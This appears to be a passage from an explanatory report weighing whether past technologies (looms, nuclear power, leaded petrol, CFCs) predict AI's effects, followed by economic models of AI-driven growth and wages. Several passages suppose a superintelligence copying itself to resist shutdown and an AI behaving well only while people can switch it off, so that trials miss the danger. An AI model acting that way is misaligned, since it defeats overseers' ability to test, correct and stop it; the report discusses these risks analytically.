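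In Allen's explanation, the new techniques needed more factories and machines than existed, so the owners of this capital earned high profits. The return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, and capital's share of national income doubled. In Allen's model, savings come from property income, so higher profits paid for more investment. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the new techniques, and wages began to rise along with productivity. If he is right, taxing profits to compensate the weavers might have slowed the growth that later benefited workers.

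Other economists attribute the pause to bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars, which made food expensive, and to the Corn Laws, which kept it expensive until 1846. Allen knows these explanations, one of which Mokyr helped to develop, but he thinks his model accounts for the figures without them. Gregory Clark disputes the figures and believes that workers gained more than anyone else, but Allen does not find Clark's data convincing.

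In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that their share of national income changed little. Both can be true because employers compare wages with the price of what they sell, such as cloth, while workers compare them with the price of what they buy, such as bread. If cloth becomes cheap and bread stays expensive, a mill owner can pay out the same share of his sales in wages while his workers can buy hardly any more food. Crafts also thinks productivity grew too slowly to raise wages much. In the working paper, he wrote that economists who want a historical example of labour-saving technology seriously harming labour's share "must look elsewhere".

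The disagreement matters for policy because, if expensive food was the main problem, Parliament could have helped by repealing the Corn Laws earlier, without restricting the machines. The cause made less difference to the workers, since on either account average living standards lagged well behind output for decades.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

In Germany, the public resisted nuclear power because people feared a disaster. Nuclear plants produced about a quarter of the country's electricity before March 2011, when a tsunami caused the accident at Fukushima in Japan. In the following weeks, some 250,000 people protested across Germany. The government closed eight of the seventeen reactors that year and the last three in April 2023.

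Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity supply and demand, and used it to predict how much each power plant would have produced with and without the phase-out. This let them separate the effect of the closures from that of the large amount of wind and solar power Germany was building at the same time, which a simple before-and-after comparison would not have done. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then calculated how much pollution the extra coal produced and how many deaths that pollution caused.

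Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha first estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. In that estimate, over 70% of the cost came from deaths due to air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), or roughly $8 million per death. In the published version of *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

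Closing the reactors did remove the risk of an accident. But Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would think the phase-out worthwhile only if they significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident, and a rough calculation supports them. The world's reactors have run for nearly 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have such an accident about once in a thousand years. If it cost €300 billion, closing them would save an average of €0.3 billion a year, a tenth of the lowest estimate of the phase-out's annual cost. The calculation works because reactors have a long safety record and even their worst accidents do limited damage, and neither is true of superintelligence.

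Yet 81% of German residents supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. People had watched Fukushima on television, but nobody can identify the Germans who died from the extra coal smoke. This is the same imbalance as with the loom, because the people nuclear power would have saved could not organise to defend it.

### Who gains

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology does not automatically raise wages. Wages rise when technology creates new tasks for workers as well as taking over old ones, and when workers have enough power to claim part of the gains. The cotton gin, for example, greatly increased cotton production in the American South, but the enslaved people who did the work did not benefit and became more valuable to their owners. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later rise in British wages partly to railways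 and other industries that needed new kinds of workers, and partly to trade unions and wider voting rights. They want governments to steer innovation towards technologies that make workers more useful.

The main reply is that nobody can tell in advance which technologies those are. Cash machines took over one of bank tellers' main tasks, but the number of tellers in the United States kept rising for decades because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Allen's model also fits poorly with the book's argument, since wages in it recover once enough capital has built up, without help from unions or reformers. If Crafts is right, British workers' share of income did not fall much anyway.

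These replies weaken the argument for steering inventions more than the argument for sharing the gains. A government can extend the vote or pay unemployment benefits without knowing which machine will displace whom. Even in Allen's model, workers waited decades for capital to catch up, and they could have used support in the meantime.

The second premise therefore holds best for governments that keep a widely useful technology out for generations, though even then nobody knows how much of the lost income resistance caused. Germany lost a lot by giving up one technology, but it remained a rich country. The premise does not count against people who would accept a technology in return for a share of what it produces. Many Luddites wanted employers to obey existing laws on training and quality, and British workers might have been better off if Parliament had bargained with them.

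## Why the record of past technologies may mislead about AI

Nobody can yet observe what superintelligence does to a society. People who judge it by printing, steam or electricity are inferring that it will probably turn out well on balance because earlier transformative technologies did.

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen made a case of this kind in a blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. When printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody could tell what they would do to the world. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped to bring the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks that anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing. He concludes that nobody can foresee the results of AI either, and he recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific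 scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He also suspects that long arguments about the future make people gloomy, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future society.

A critic might answer that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen replies that keeping things as they are is not an option. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and slow technological change, but he expects AI to end the slow change whatever anyone decides, and thinks the dominance may end soon too. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", because a country that held back AI would go through the upheaval anyway and might get nothing for it. He supports research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has helped fund some.

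Cowen expects AI to do far more good than harm. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, as he claims, that expectation has to come largely from how earlier technologies turned out. His claim is also too strong. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt years before anyone built a bomb, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People may be bad at predicting how a technology will change religion or politics and still be able to see that it could destroy a city.

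### Treating uncertainty as safety

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Not knowing what the aliens wanted would reassure nobody. Listing dozens of other things they might do, such as buying uranium or colonising Venus, would not make an attack less likely, because the length of the list depends only on the writer's imagination. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% and complained that Cowen gave no number.

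Alexander's rule for total ignorance, which would give a 50% probability to any statement about which he knew nothing, has a similar flaw. "The aliens are conquerors", "the aliens are traders" and "the aliens are missionaries" can't each have a 50% chance if only one of them can be true. Ignorance alone doesn't produce a probability, so Alexander has to argue for his 33% just as much as Cowen has to argue for his optimism.

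Tyler Cowen had asked for historical reasoning, and in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a different precedent, nuclear weapons. He argued that AGI could do the work of 100 million of the world's best researchers, which would speed up economic growth but could also produce new biological weapons. In the early Cold War, he wrote, stray geese nearly triggered the systems that warned of a nuclear attack. He concluded that people who build something so powerful must be able to control it reliably, and he saw no convincing plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people.

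Aschenbrenner also pointed out that Cowen had taken an agnostic position before. A year earlier, Cowen had said that forecasts of AGI arriving soon made his head hurt. The people who had correctly predicted rapid progress, including the founders of Anthropic, were among those most worried about controlling AI. Their success shows that parts of AI's future were predictable, though it doesn't prove they are right about the dangers.

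Yet Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen on many points. He expected the benefits of AI to exceed the harms, thought a six-month pause in 2023 would achieve little, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years. He proposed a huge research effort on alignment, modelled on the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines, and independent auditors to test powerful models before release. His proposals show a gap in the last step of Cowen's argument. Even if the world will change anyway, people can still choose how fast to go and which precautions to take.

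### Electricity or a more capable group of agents

A "reference class" is the group of past cases someone uses to predict a new one. Alexander shows how much the predicted risk from AI depends on which class one chooses. The risk is close to zero if AI belongs with the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everybody, but close to 100% if it belongs with the dozen or so occasions on which a more intelligent species arose and wiped out its predecessor. Readers of the internet forum LessWrong call such disputes "reference class tennis" because either side can always respond with another class.

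The comparison with successor species is weaker than Alexander suggests. Some early human species evolved into later ones instead of being killed off by them, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA. Bostrom claims only that the better technology of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals and Denisovans. People also design and test AI systems and decide whether to release them, while Neanderthals had no such control over the emergence of *Homo sapiens*.

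We can judge whether the record of past technologies applies to AI by asking what made those technologies safe and whether AI has the same features. Electricity doesn't make plans, and a power station can't copy itself to another site when its owner tries to shut it down. It also needs people to design, fuel and repair it. An AI that drafts letters on request is like electricity in most of these respects. A superintelligence with its own goals would be more like a group of very capable agents, and the history of electricity is poor evidence about how such a group would treat people.

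The right reference class can also depend on the question. Vivek S, commenting on AgentMa's post *But AI is Different* (2026), considers earlier technologies a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But he thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that because television and telephones didn't automate all intellectual work, AI won't either, since AI has a much clearer way of doing so. The comparison is disputed even for how AI will spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect slow adoption, but the AI Futures Project disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

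### What survivors can learn from surviving

No record of past technologies could include one that killed everybody, because nobody would be left to write the record.

In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković used a simple model to show why survivors may underestimate the risk of a disaster that could have killed them. As an illustration, suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of striking each of 1,000 planets, and kills all intelligent life on 90% of the planets it strikes. It strikes 500 planets and leaves observers on 50 of them, while the other 500 planets keep their observers. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have observers, or about 9%, have the disaster in their past. Observers who estimated the risk from their own planet's history would therefore put it at 9% on average instead of 50%, and the error would be larger for a deadlier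 disaster.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concluded that scientists who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and other disasters that can destroy observers. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) proposed an upper limit on the frequency of cosmic disasters that avoids this bias, but the limit covers only disasters unrelated to human activity, so it doesn't apply to inventions.

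In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that nobody could discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates made from the historical record. Extending the example to include 1,000 planets where the disaster can't happen gives some support to his view. Suppose an observer finds no disaster in her planet's past but doesn't know which kind of planet it is. Of the planets with a clean record, 500 are dangerous and 1,000 are safe, so she should put the chance that hers is dangerous at one third. She would have reached the same answer without thinking about survivorship, because a dangerous planet has a 50% chance of a clean record and a safe one has a 100% chance.

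Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to count observers. But someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun held one bullet rather than five, even though he could not have observed his own death. Humanity's survival is likewise some evidence that technology is fairly safe.

Ordinary survivorship bias does more to weaken the economic case, because economic historians mostly measure the incomes of societies that still exist. Bostrom knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, but he points out that European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The same inventions count as progress in the economic history of Europe. If superintelligent AI would be like the arrival of a more capable group, the experience of the Tasmanians is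 at least as relevant as that of the British.

### Thirty harmless technologies

A clean record also proves less than people tend to expect when it is short. Suppose the world has adopted 30 transformative technologies and none has caused a catastrophe. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, devised a rule in the eighteenth century for estimating the chance that the next case will break such a run. He began by treating every possible rate, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, and then adjusted for the evidence. If k of the n cases so far were catastrophes, the chance that the next one will be is

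(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If none of 30 past technologies caused a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, that the next one will. With Alexander's hundred inventions, the chance is about 1%. Bringing the estimate below one in a thousand would take about a thousand harmless technologies.

The 3% figure illustrates how little a short record can prove and is not an estimate of the risk from AI. Laplace's rule starts from a very pessimistic assumption here, giving the first technology a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who instead assumed that about one technology in a thousand is catastrophic would hardly change that estimate after 30 harmless ones. In both cases the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption.

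If every technology had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, 30 technologies in a row would still cause none 40% of the time. If the chance were 10%, that would happen only 4% of the time. The record therefore makes a risk of 10% per technology hard to believe, but it is consistent with 3%, which would be an enormous risk to take with everybody's life.

Laplace used his rule of succession to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that someone who understands why it rises can be far more confident than the rule implies. Likewise, a good explanation of why a particular AI system is safe or dangerous would be better evidence than a list of 30 earlier technologies.

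The record also depends on what is counted. If every patented pump is a separate entry, the record contains millions of harmless technologies, but the safety of pumps is no guide to the safety of hydrogen bombs. Nuclear weapons are hard to classify because estimates of the risk they posed differ widely. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Lundgren, whose 2013 estimate Bostrom cites, used a list of near misses to calculate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, believe the risk was always very low. If Kennedy was right, at least one technology counted as harmless came close to causing a catastrophe.

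### Mistakes that people could reverse

Some past technologies did great harm, and the record looks as good as it does partly because people could stop using them. The American inventor Thomas Midgley Jr. was responsible for two. He found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and he helped develop Freon, a refrigerant made of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The lead poisoned people, and the CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments eventually banned both, as an economist recalls in the commentary *The right way to regulate AI* (Oman Observer, 2024).

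The corrections took a long time. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Governments acted faster on CFCs. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. People could still make these corrections after long delays because, although some of the companies that sold the chemicals fought the bans, the chemicals themselves could not resist a ban or take away people's power to impose one. People also had alternatives, such as unleaded petrol and other refrigerants.

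They also had some luck with the chemistry. Bostrom notes that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and he imagines a world in which industry used far more of them and their effect on the climate was dramatic but delayed. By the time people in that world noticed the warming, it might have been too late to prevent most of it.

The economist in the Oman Observer recommends small-scale experiments with AI while any damage is still limited, and reforms that would make it easier to stop using AI later. This is sensible for harms that appear in small trials. If pupils learn less with an AI tutor, the school can go back to its old lessons. But an AI system might behave well as long as people could switch it off and badly once they couldn't, and a small trial would not reveal this.

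### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black ones, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. A few dozen draws could easily miss a rare black ball, and nobody would be left to record drawing one. The metaphor also raises the problem of reference classes, since a long run of white balls is reassuring only if the next ball comes from the same mixture.

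The atomic bomb may be an example of such luck. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough. Governments there would have had to confiscate everyday materials and keep everybody under surveillance, and he expects people would still have destroyed many cities. When Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known whether bombs would be easy or hard to build.

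Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The change would have to be drastic, because states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, governments often fail to solve shared problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

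A black ball could let small groups cause mass destruction, give governments an incentive to attack first, or give millions of people an incentive to take small actions that together ruin the planet. It could also cause a catastrophe by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with a force of 4 to 8 megatons. The force reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the scientists were wrong about the lithium and not about the atmosphere.

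Superintelligence could be an accident of this kind if its developers wrongly believed it was safe. They might also know about the danger and build it anyway for fear that a rival would do so first. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe doubt that people could wait for a clear threat and then agree on a response, since more than half a century of nuclear danger has produced only limited disarmament.

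Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, superintelligence may not be the black ball. He also admits that the metaphor is limited because inventors usually know something about a ball before they draw it, so they can try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He opposes halting all technological development, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe.

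### The poor record of "this time is different"

People who think AI breaks the pattern also have to account for earlier warnings of catastrophe that proved wrong. Before a heavy-ion collider opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, some people feared that it would create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists took the idea seriously enough to write a detailed report on it, which Tegmark and Bostrom describe. The collider ran for about 25 years without any such disaster.

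According to the sceptical post *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that experts consistently overestimate the risks from their own field and that forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. The second finding is now a somewhat weaker reason to doubt forecasts about advanced AI, because the post accepts forecasts of one year, and even five, as reasonable, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027. What a superintelligence would do after that is much harder to predict.

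AgentMa thinks the case that AI could cause human extinction depends mainly on the premise that AI is different, and that defenders of this premise have made it impossible to refute. If a critic says that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the defenders answer that slaves had human goals and limited power. If the critic names a bottleneck, they answer that a superintelligence would get around it. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people's estimates of the risk range from 1% to 50%.

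Abstract arguments about society also tend to produce bad predictions. AgentMa points out that scholars still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to GDP, even with full archives. The post quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who argued fiercely about the working class and the laws of history. None of them anticipated how much economic development would depend on dispersed knowledge, voluntary exchange and entrepreneurs. People debating AI today may be missing something just as important.

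That is a good reason for humility, but the premise is easier to test than AgentMa suggests. In May 2026 AgentMa wrote that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes AI better at improving AI. Six months later, METR's estimate for Anthropic suggested that AI had begun to speed up AI research. This is only an early sign, but it is evidence, because the estimate could have shown no speedup.

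AgentMa's scepticism also counts against the optimists. If nobody can predict an unprecedented system, nobody can be confident that it will resemble earlier technologies, as Luci, a self-described AI agent, noted in a comment on the Substack version of *But AI is Different*.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) compare "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, with sceptics, leaving aside whether the transformation would be good. They argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about three questions that science can't settle: whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down.

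Both camps have made bad extrapolations. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who believes that such growth always levels off, estimated in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

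Fisher and Severini think transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof, because they have to show that machine intelligence is possible, that history follows stable long-run patterns, and that progress will stay exponential. That standard is fair for people who are certain that AGI is coming, but too demanding for people who only think the risk deserves attention. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will overtake people doesn't have to prove that it will. Progress also doesn't have to stay exponential for AI to overtake people, as long as it continues for long enough.

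They also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. Companies and governments that expect AGI whatever they do will race to build it first, and if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Cowen's claim that people have already taken the plunge could have the same effect, since those who accept it have little reason to look for another option.

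## How large the gains from AI could be, and who would receive them

AI could make people richer by producing goods and services, and by doing the research that makes production more efficient. Economists' estimates of the gain range from a barely noticeable rise in growth to explosive growth within a few years. The estimates differ largely because economists disagree about how many essential tasks AI would leave to people. The number of those tasks also affects whether most people could still live on their wages.

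### Automating production

In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. They started from an older model in which either a worker or a machine does each task. Call α the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, which in this model also measures how much of the work machines do. If technology improves at a rate g_A, income per person grows at

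g = g_A / (1 − α)

Growth is faster than g_A, the rate at which technology improves, because people invest part of the extra output in more machines, which raise output again. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the work and 2% when they do half.

Machines have taken over a great deal of work since 1870, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, which is a problem for this model. Computer users have not become 100 million times as productive, although Charles Jones, one of the three economists, points out that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist (2026).

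Aghion and his co-authors explain this with an observation William Baumol made in 1967. When an industry becomes very productive, its products get cheap and its share of the economy often shrinks. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Suppose a building firm employs ten designers and ten builders, and each house takes a year of work from one designer and one builder. The firm finishes ten houses a year. If AI does all the design instantly and for free, the ten builders can still finish only ten houses. The firm could retrain its designers as builders and finish twenty, but better design software could not raise output any further.

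Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for such bottlenecks. If AI can do an unlimited amount of some tasks and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible, as in the building firm before anyone retrains. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited amount of a single task would make output unlimited.

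| Tasks AI does without limit | Share of GDP | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.25) | (σ = 0.5) | (σ = 0.75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 2% | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which implies that unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by only about 19%. With σ = 0.5, which Jones and other co-authors use elsewhere, the gain is 50%. Published estimates of σ range from below one to above one, so economists can't rule out either small or enormous gains. The formula also understates the gain because it assumes that the displaced designers never become builders and that AI never invents anything.

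If AI and robots could do every task, human labour would no longer limit output, and machines could build more machines. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, calculates the growth rate in this case as the share of output that people invest, multiplied by the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, minus the rate at which machines wear out. If a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents a year, people invest 40% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 15% a year. Better machines would make it grow faster.

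Land, energy and minerals would eventually slow this down. But Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, and that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If natural resources kept a 5% share and machines earned the rest, the first formula would give growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

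### Automating research

Technology has improved at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, even though the number of researchers has grown enormously, so many economists conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. AI could supply the extra researchers needed to keep up progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

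More research improves technology, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more computers to do research. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much technology improves when research increases. Let r be the number of times technology doubles when research doubles once. For the whole American economy, one well-known estimate of r is about 1/3, which means that doubling research eventually makes technology 26% better. The richer economy can then afford 26% more research, which improves technology by another 8%, and the next round adds less than 3%. The gains keep shrinking, and technology ends up about 41% better in total. If r were above 1, each round would add more than the last and growth would explode.

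The returns seem to be much higher in the fields that AI depends on. Trammell and Korinek report evidence that r is above 1 for AI software and about 5 for computer chips, assuming that advances in other industries did not contribute to progress in chips.

Automating production as well makes a growth explosion easier, because the extra output can be invested in machines that produce more output. In one version of the model, growth explodes if r is greater than 1 − α. When machines do a third of production (α = 1/3), r has to exceed 2/3. When they do three quarters, r only has to exceed 1/4, which is less than the estimate of r for the whole economy. However, this version assumes σ = 1, so it has no severe bottlenecks.

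Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the feedback between different fields of research with the feedback through higher output. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields produces a singularity within six years. In such models, output becomes infinite at a singularity, so the model no longer describes anything possible. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

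More virtual researchers might still achieve little if they have to wait for experiments, or if AI has to learn from data that only the real economy can generate. Creative destruction could also limit the gains. The $40 million pump in the earlier example would be worth only about $2 million if a better one replaced it after ten weeks on average instead of five years, and no firm would spend more than that to invent it. Aghion, Jones and Jones built a model in which automating part of research slows growth for this reason. But this limit applies to firms that do research for monopoly profits, and governments could pay for research themselves.

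### The range of estimates

At a conference in Shanghai in September 2026, Aghion gave a fairly cautious estimate that AI would add about 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade (Chen, 2026, *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*). Of this, 0.68 points would come from automating production and at least 0.4 from new ideas. After ten years, productivity would be about 11% higher than without AI. Aghion warned that these gains also require good schools, protection for workers and enough competition. In the United States, productivity grew quickly during the computer boom of 1996 to 2005 but slowed after dominant firms had made it harder for newcomers to enter. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI would add less than 0.1 points a year.

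Jones and Tonetti simulated growth further into the future. In one simulation, machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate they have in American business since 1950, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. In another, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income in that simulation becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

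These simulations rely on data that Jones and Tonetti collected by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in the past. In their baseline, machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's answers overstated past automation by a factor of two, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, compares three scenarios for the United States without giving their probabilities. By 2030, AI raises GDP by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year. In all three, AI contributes little through new ideas. Korinek and colleagues think this contribution is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between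 research and automation. The scenarios also leave out rapid progress in robotics.

As Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. The evidence from late 2026 favours the optimists on research more than on production. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the research loop has started in the field where its returns seem highest. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has halved about every year. In their faster simulation, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines gain on workers by only 9.5% a year, though they apply this rate to every task in the economy, including plumbing.

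The wider economy had changed little. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market up to September 2026 as relatively muted, which could mean that the effects will stay small or that an extreme scenario is just beginning. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews studies with conflicting results, including job growth in European occupations more exposed to AI and job losses in American areas that adopted it. Economic statistics may not show in time which is happening, because GDP would show little early sign of an explosion that began in research.

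GDP also misses some of what people would gain. Conversable Economist suggests that treatments for cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's could matter more than faster growth. But the benefits may arrive later than the dangers. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks slow the gains but could speed up the risks, because someone who uses AI to disable one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

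### Do "labour" and "capital" mislead economists?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an economics education makes people worse at thinking about AGI. Economists learn to divide the inputs of production into labour (people) and capital (such as injection-moulding machines). AGI would be made of chips and robots, so economists class it as capital. But like a person, and unlike a moulding machine, it could found companies, learn new skills and take on whatever job needed doing.

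Byrnes also doubts that AGI would have a stable price. Economists teach that a growing population doesn't make workers worthless, because new people also create demand and start businesses. They also teach that products get cheaper as factories make more of them. If both are true of AGI, making more of it would sustain demand while lowering its cost, so companies would keep making more. Byrnes compares this growth to that of a bacterium that can copy itself in a day.

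Some economists agree with him. One economics professor proposed replacing the categories of labour and capital with physical work and information processing. A critic replied that a market can balance at every moment even while supply, demand and price keep changing, and that shortages of chips or electricity could raise costs. The critic thought economists understand the concepts well enough but don't expect AI to become so capable.

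Published models support the critic on the first point. Trammell and Korinek classify robots as capital, but their robots build more robots, do any job and produce explosive growth. They even compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. Byrnes is more persuasive about the assumptions behind economists' forecasts. He complains that Acemoglu, in making his low estimate, assumes without argument that no AI technique far beyond today's will appear within ten years. That assumption may be reasonable, but readers should know that the estimate depends on it.

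Byrnes's most serious objection is that economists study trade and tend to forget that a powerful group can also take what it wants by force. No growth model in this section includes that possibility.

### Wages when machines can do the other work

AI most directly threatens one of the five assumptions behind creative destruction, that displaced workers can find other work. As long as AI leaves some essential tasks to people, it can raise their wages. Jones notes that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that year that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, and the rest of their work became more valuable. Uber drivers would have fewer tasks left, because a self-driving car can do nearly the whole job.

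Howitt's farmers found new work because they could do things that tractors couldn't. New occupations may appear this time too, but people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities. Trammell and Korinek point out that once machines have all of these abilities, they can do any new job that people can.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, concludes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that wages would then depend on the cost of replacing a person with a machine. Suppose the computers that could replace an accountant would otherwise earn their owner $50,000 a year. No employer would pay her much more than that, and if she asked for less, employers would rather hire her than rent the computers, so her wage would settle near $50,000. If better software let half as many computers do her job, her wage would fall to about $25,000, unless the computers had become more valuable for other work.

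People might keep their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated, because it contributes too little to growth to justify the computing power. But labour's share of income would fall towards zero. If people did the work of 4 billion workers and machines did the work of 400 billion, wages would make up about 1% of income.

Workers could still earn good wages from a small share of a huge income, but economists disagree about whether they would. In 2024 Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated a transition to full automation in which wages first rose and then fell to a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but think the later fall depends on how the transition unfolds.

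Their comparison with immigration helps explain why. If robots have different strengths from people, people as a whole gain by trading with them, although some occupations lose. If robots have exactly the same skills, wages stagnate. If robots and people also compete for a fixed amount of land, wages can fall towards zero. Investors could make things worse by spending on robots instead of tools that make workers more productive.

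The owners of the robots could outbid everyone else for the land and energy needed to grow food. This undermines the common reassurance that if rich people kept all the robots' output for themselves, everyone else could go on working and trading with one another as they do now.

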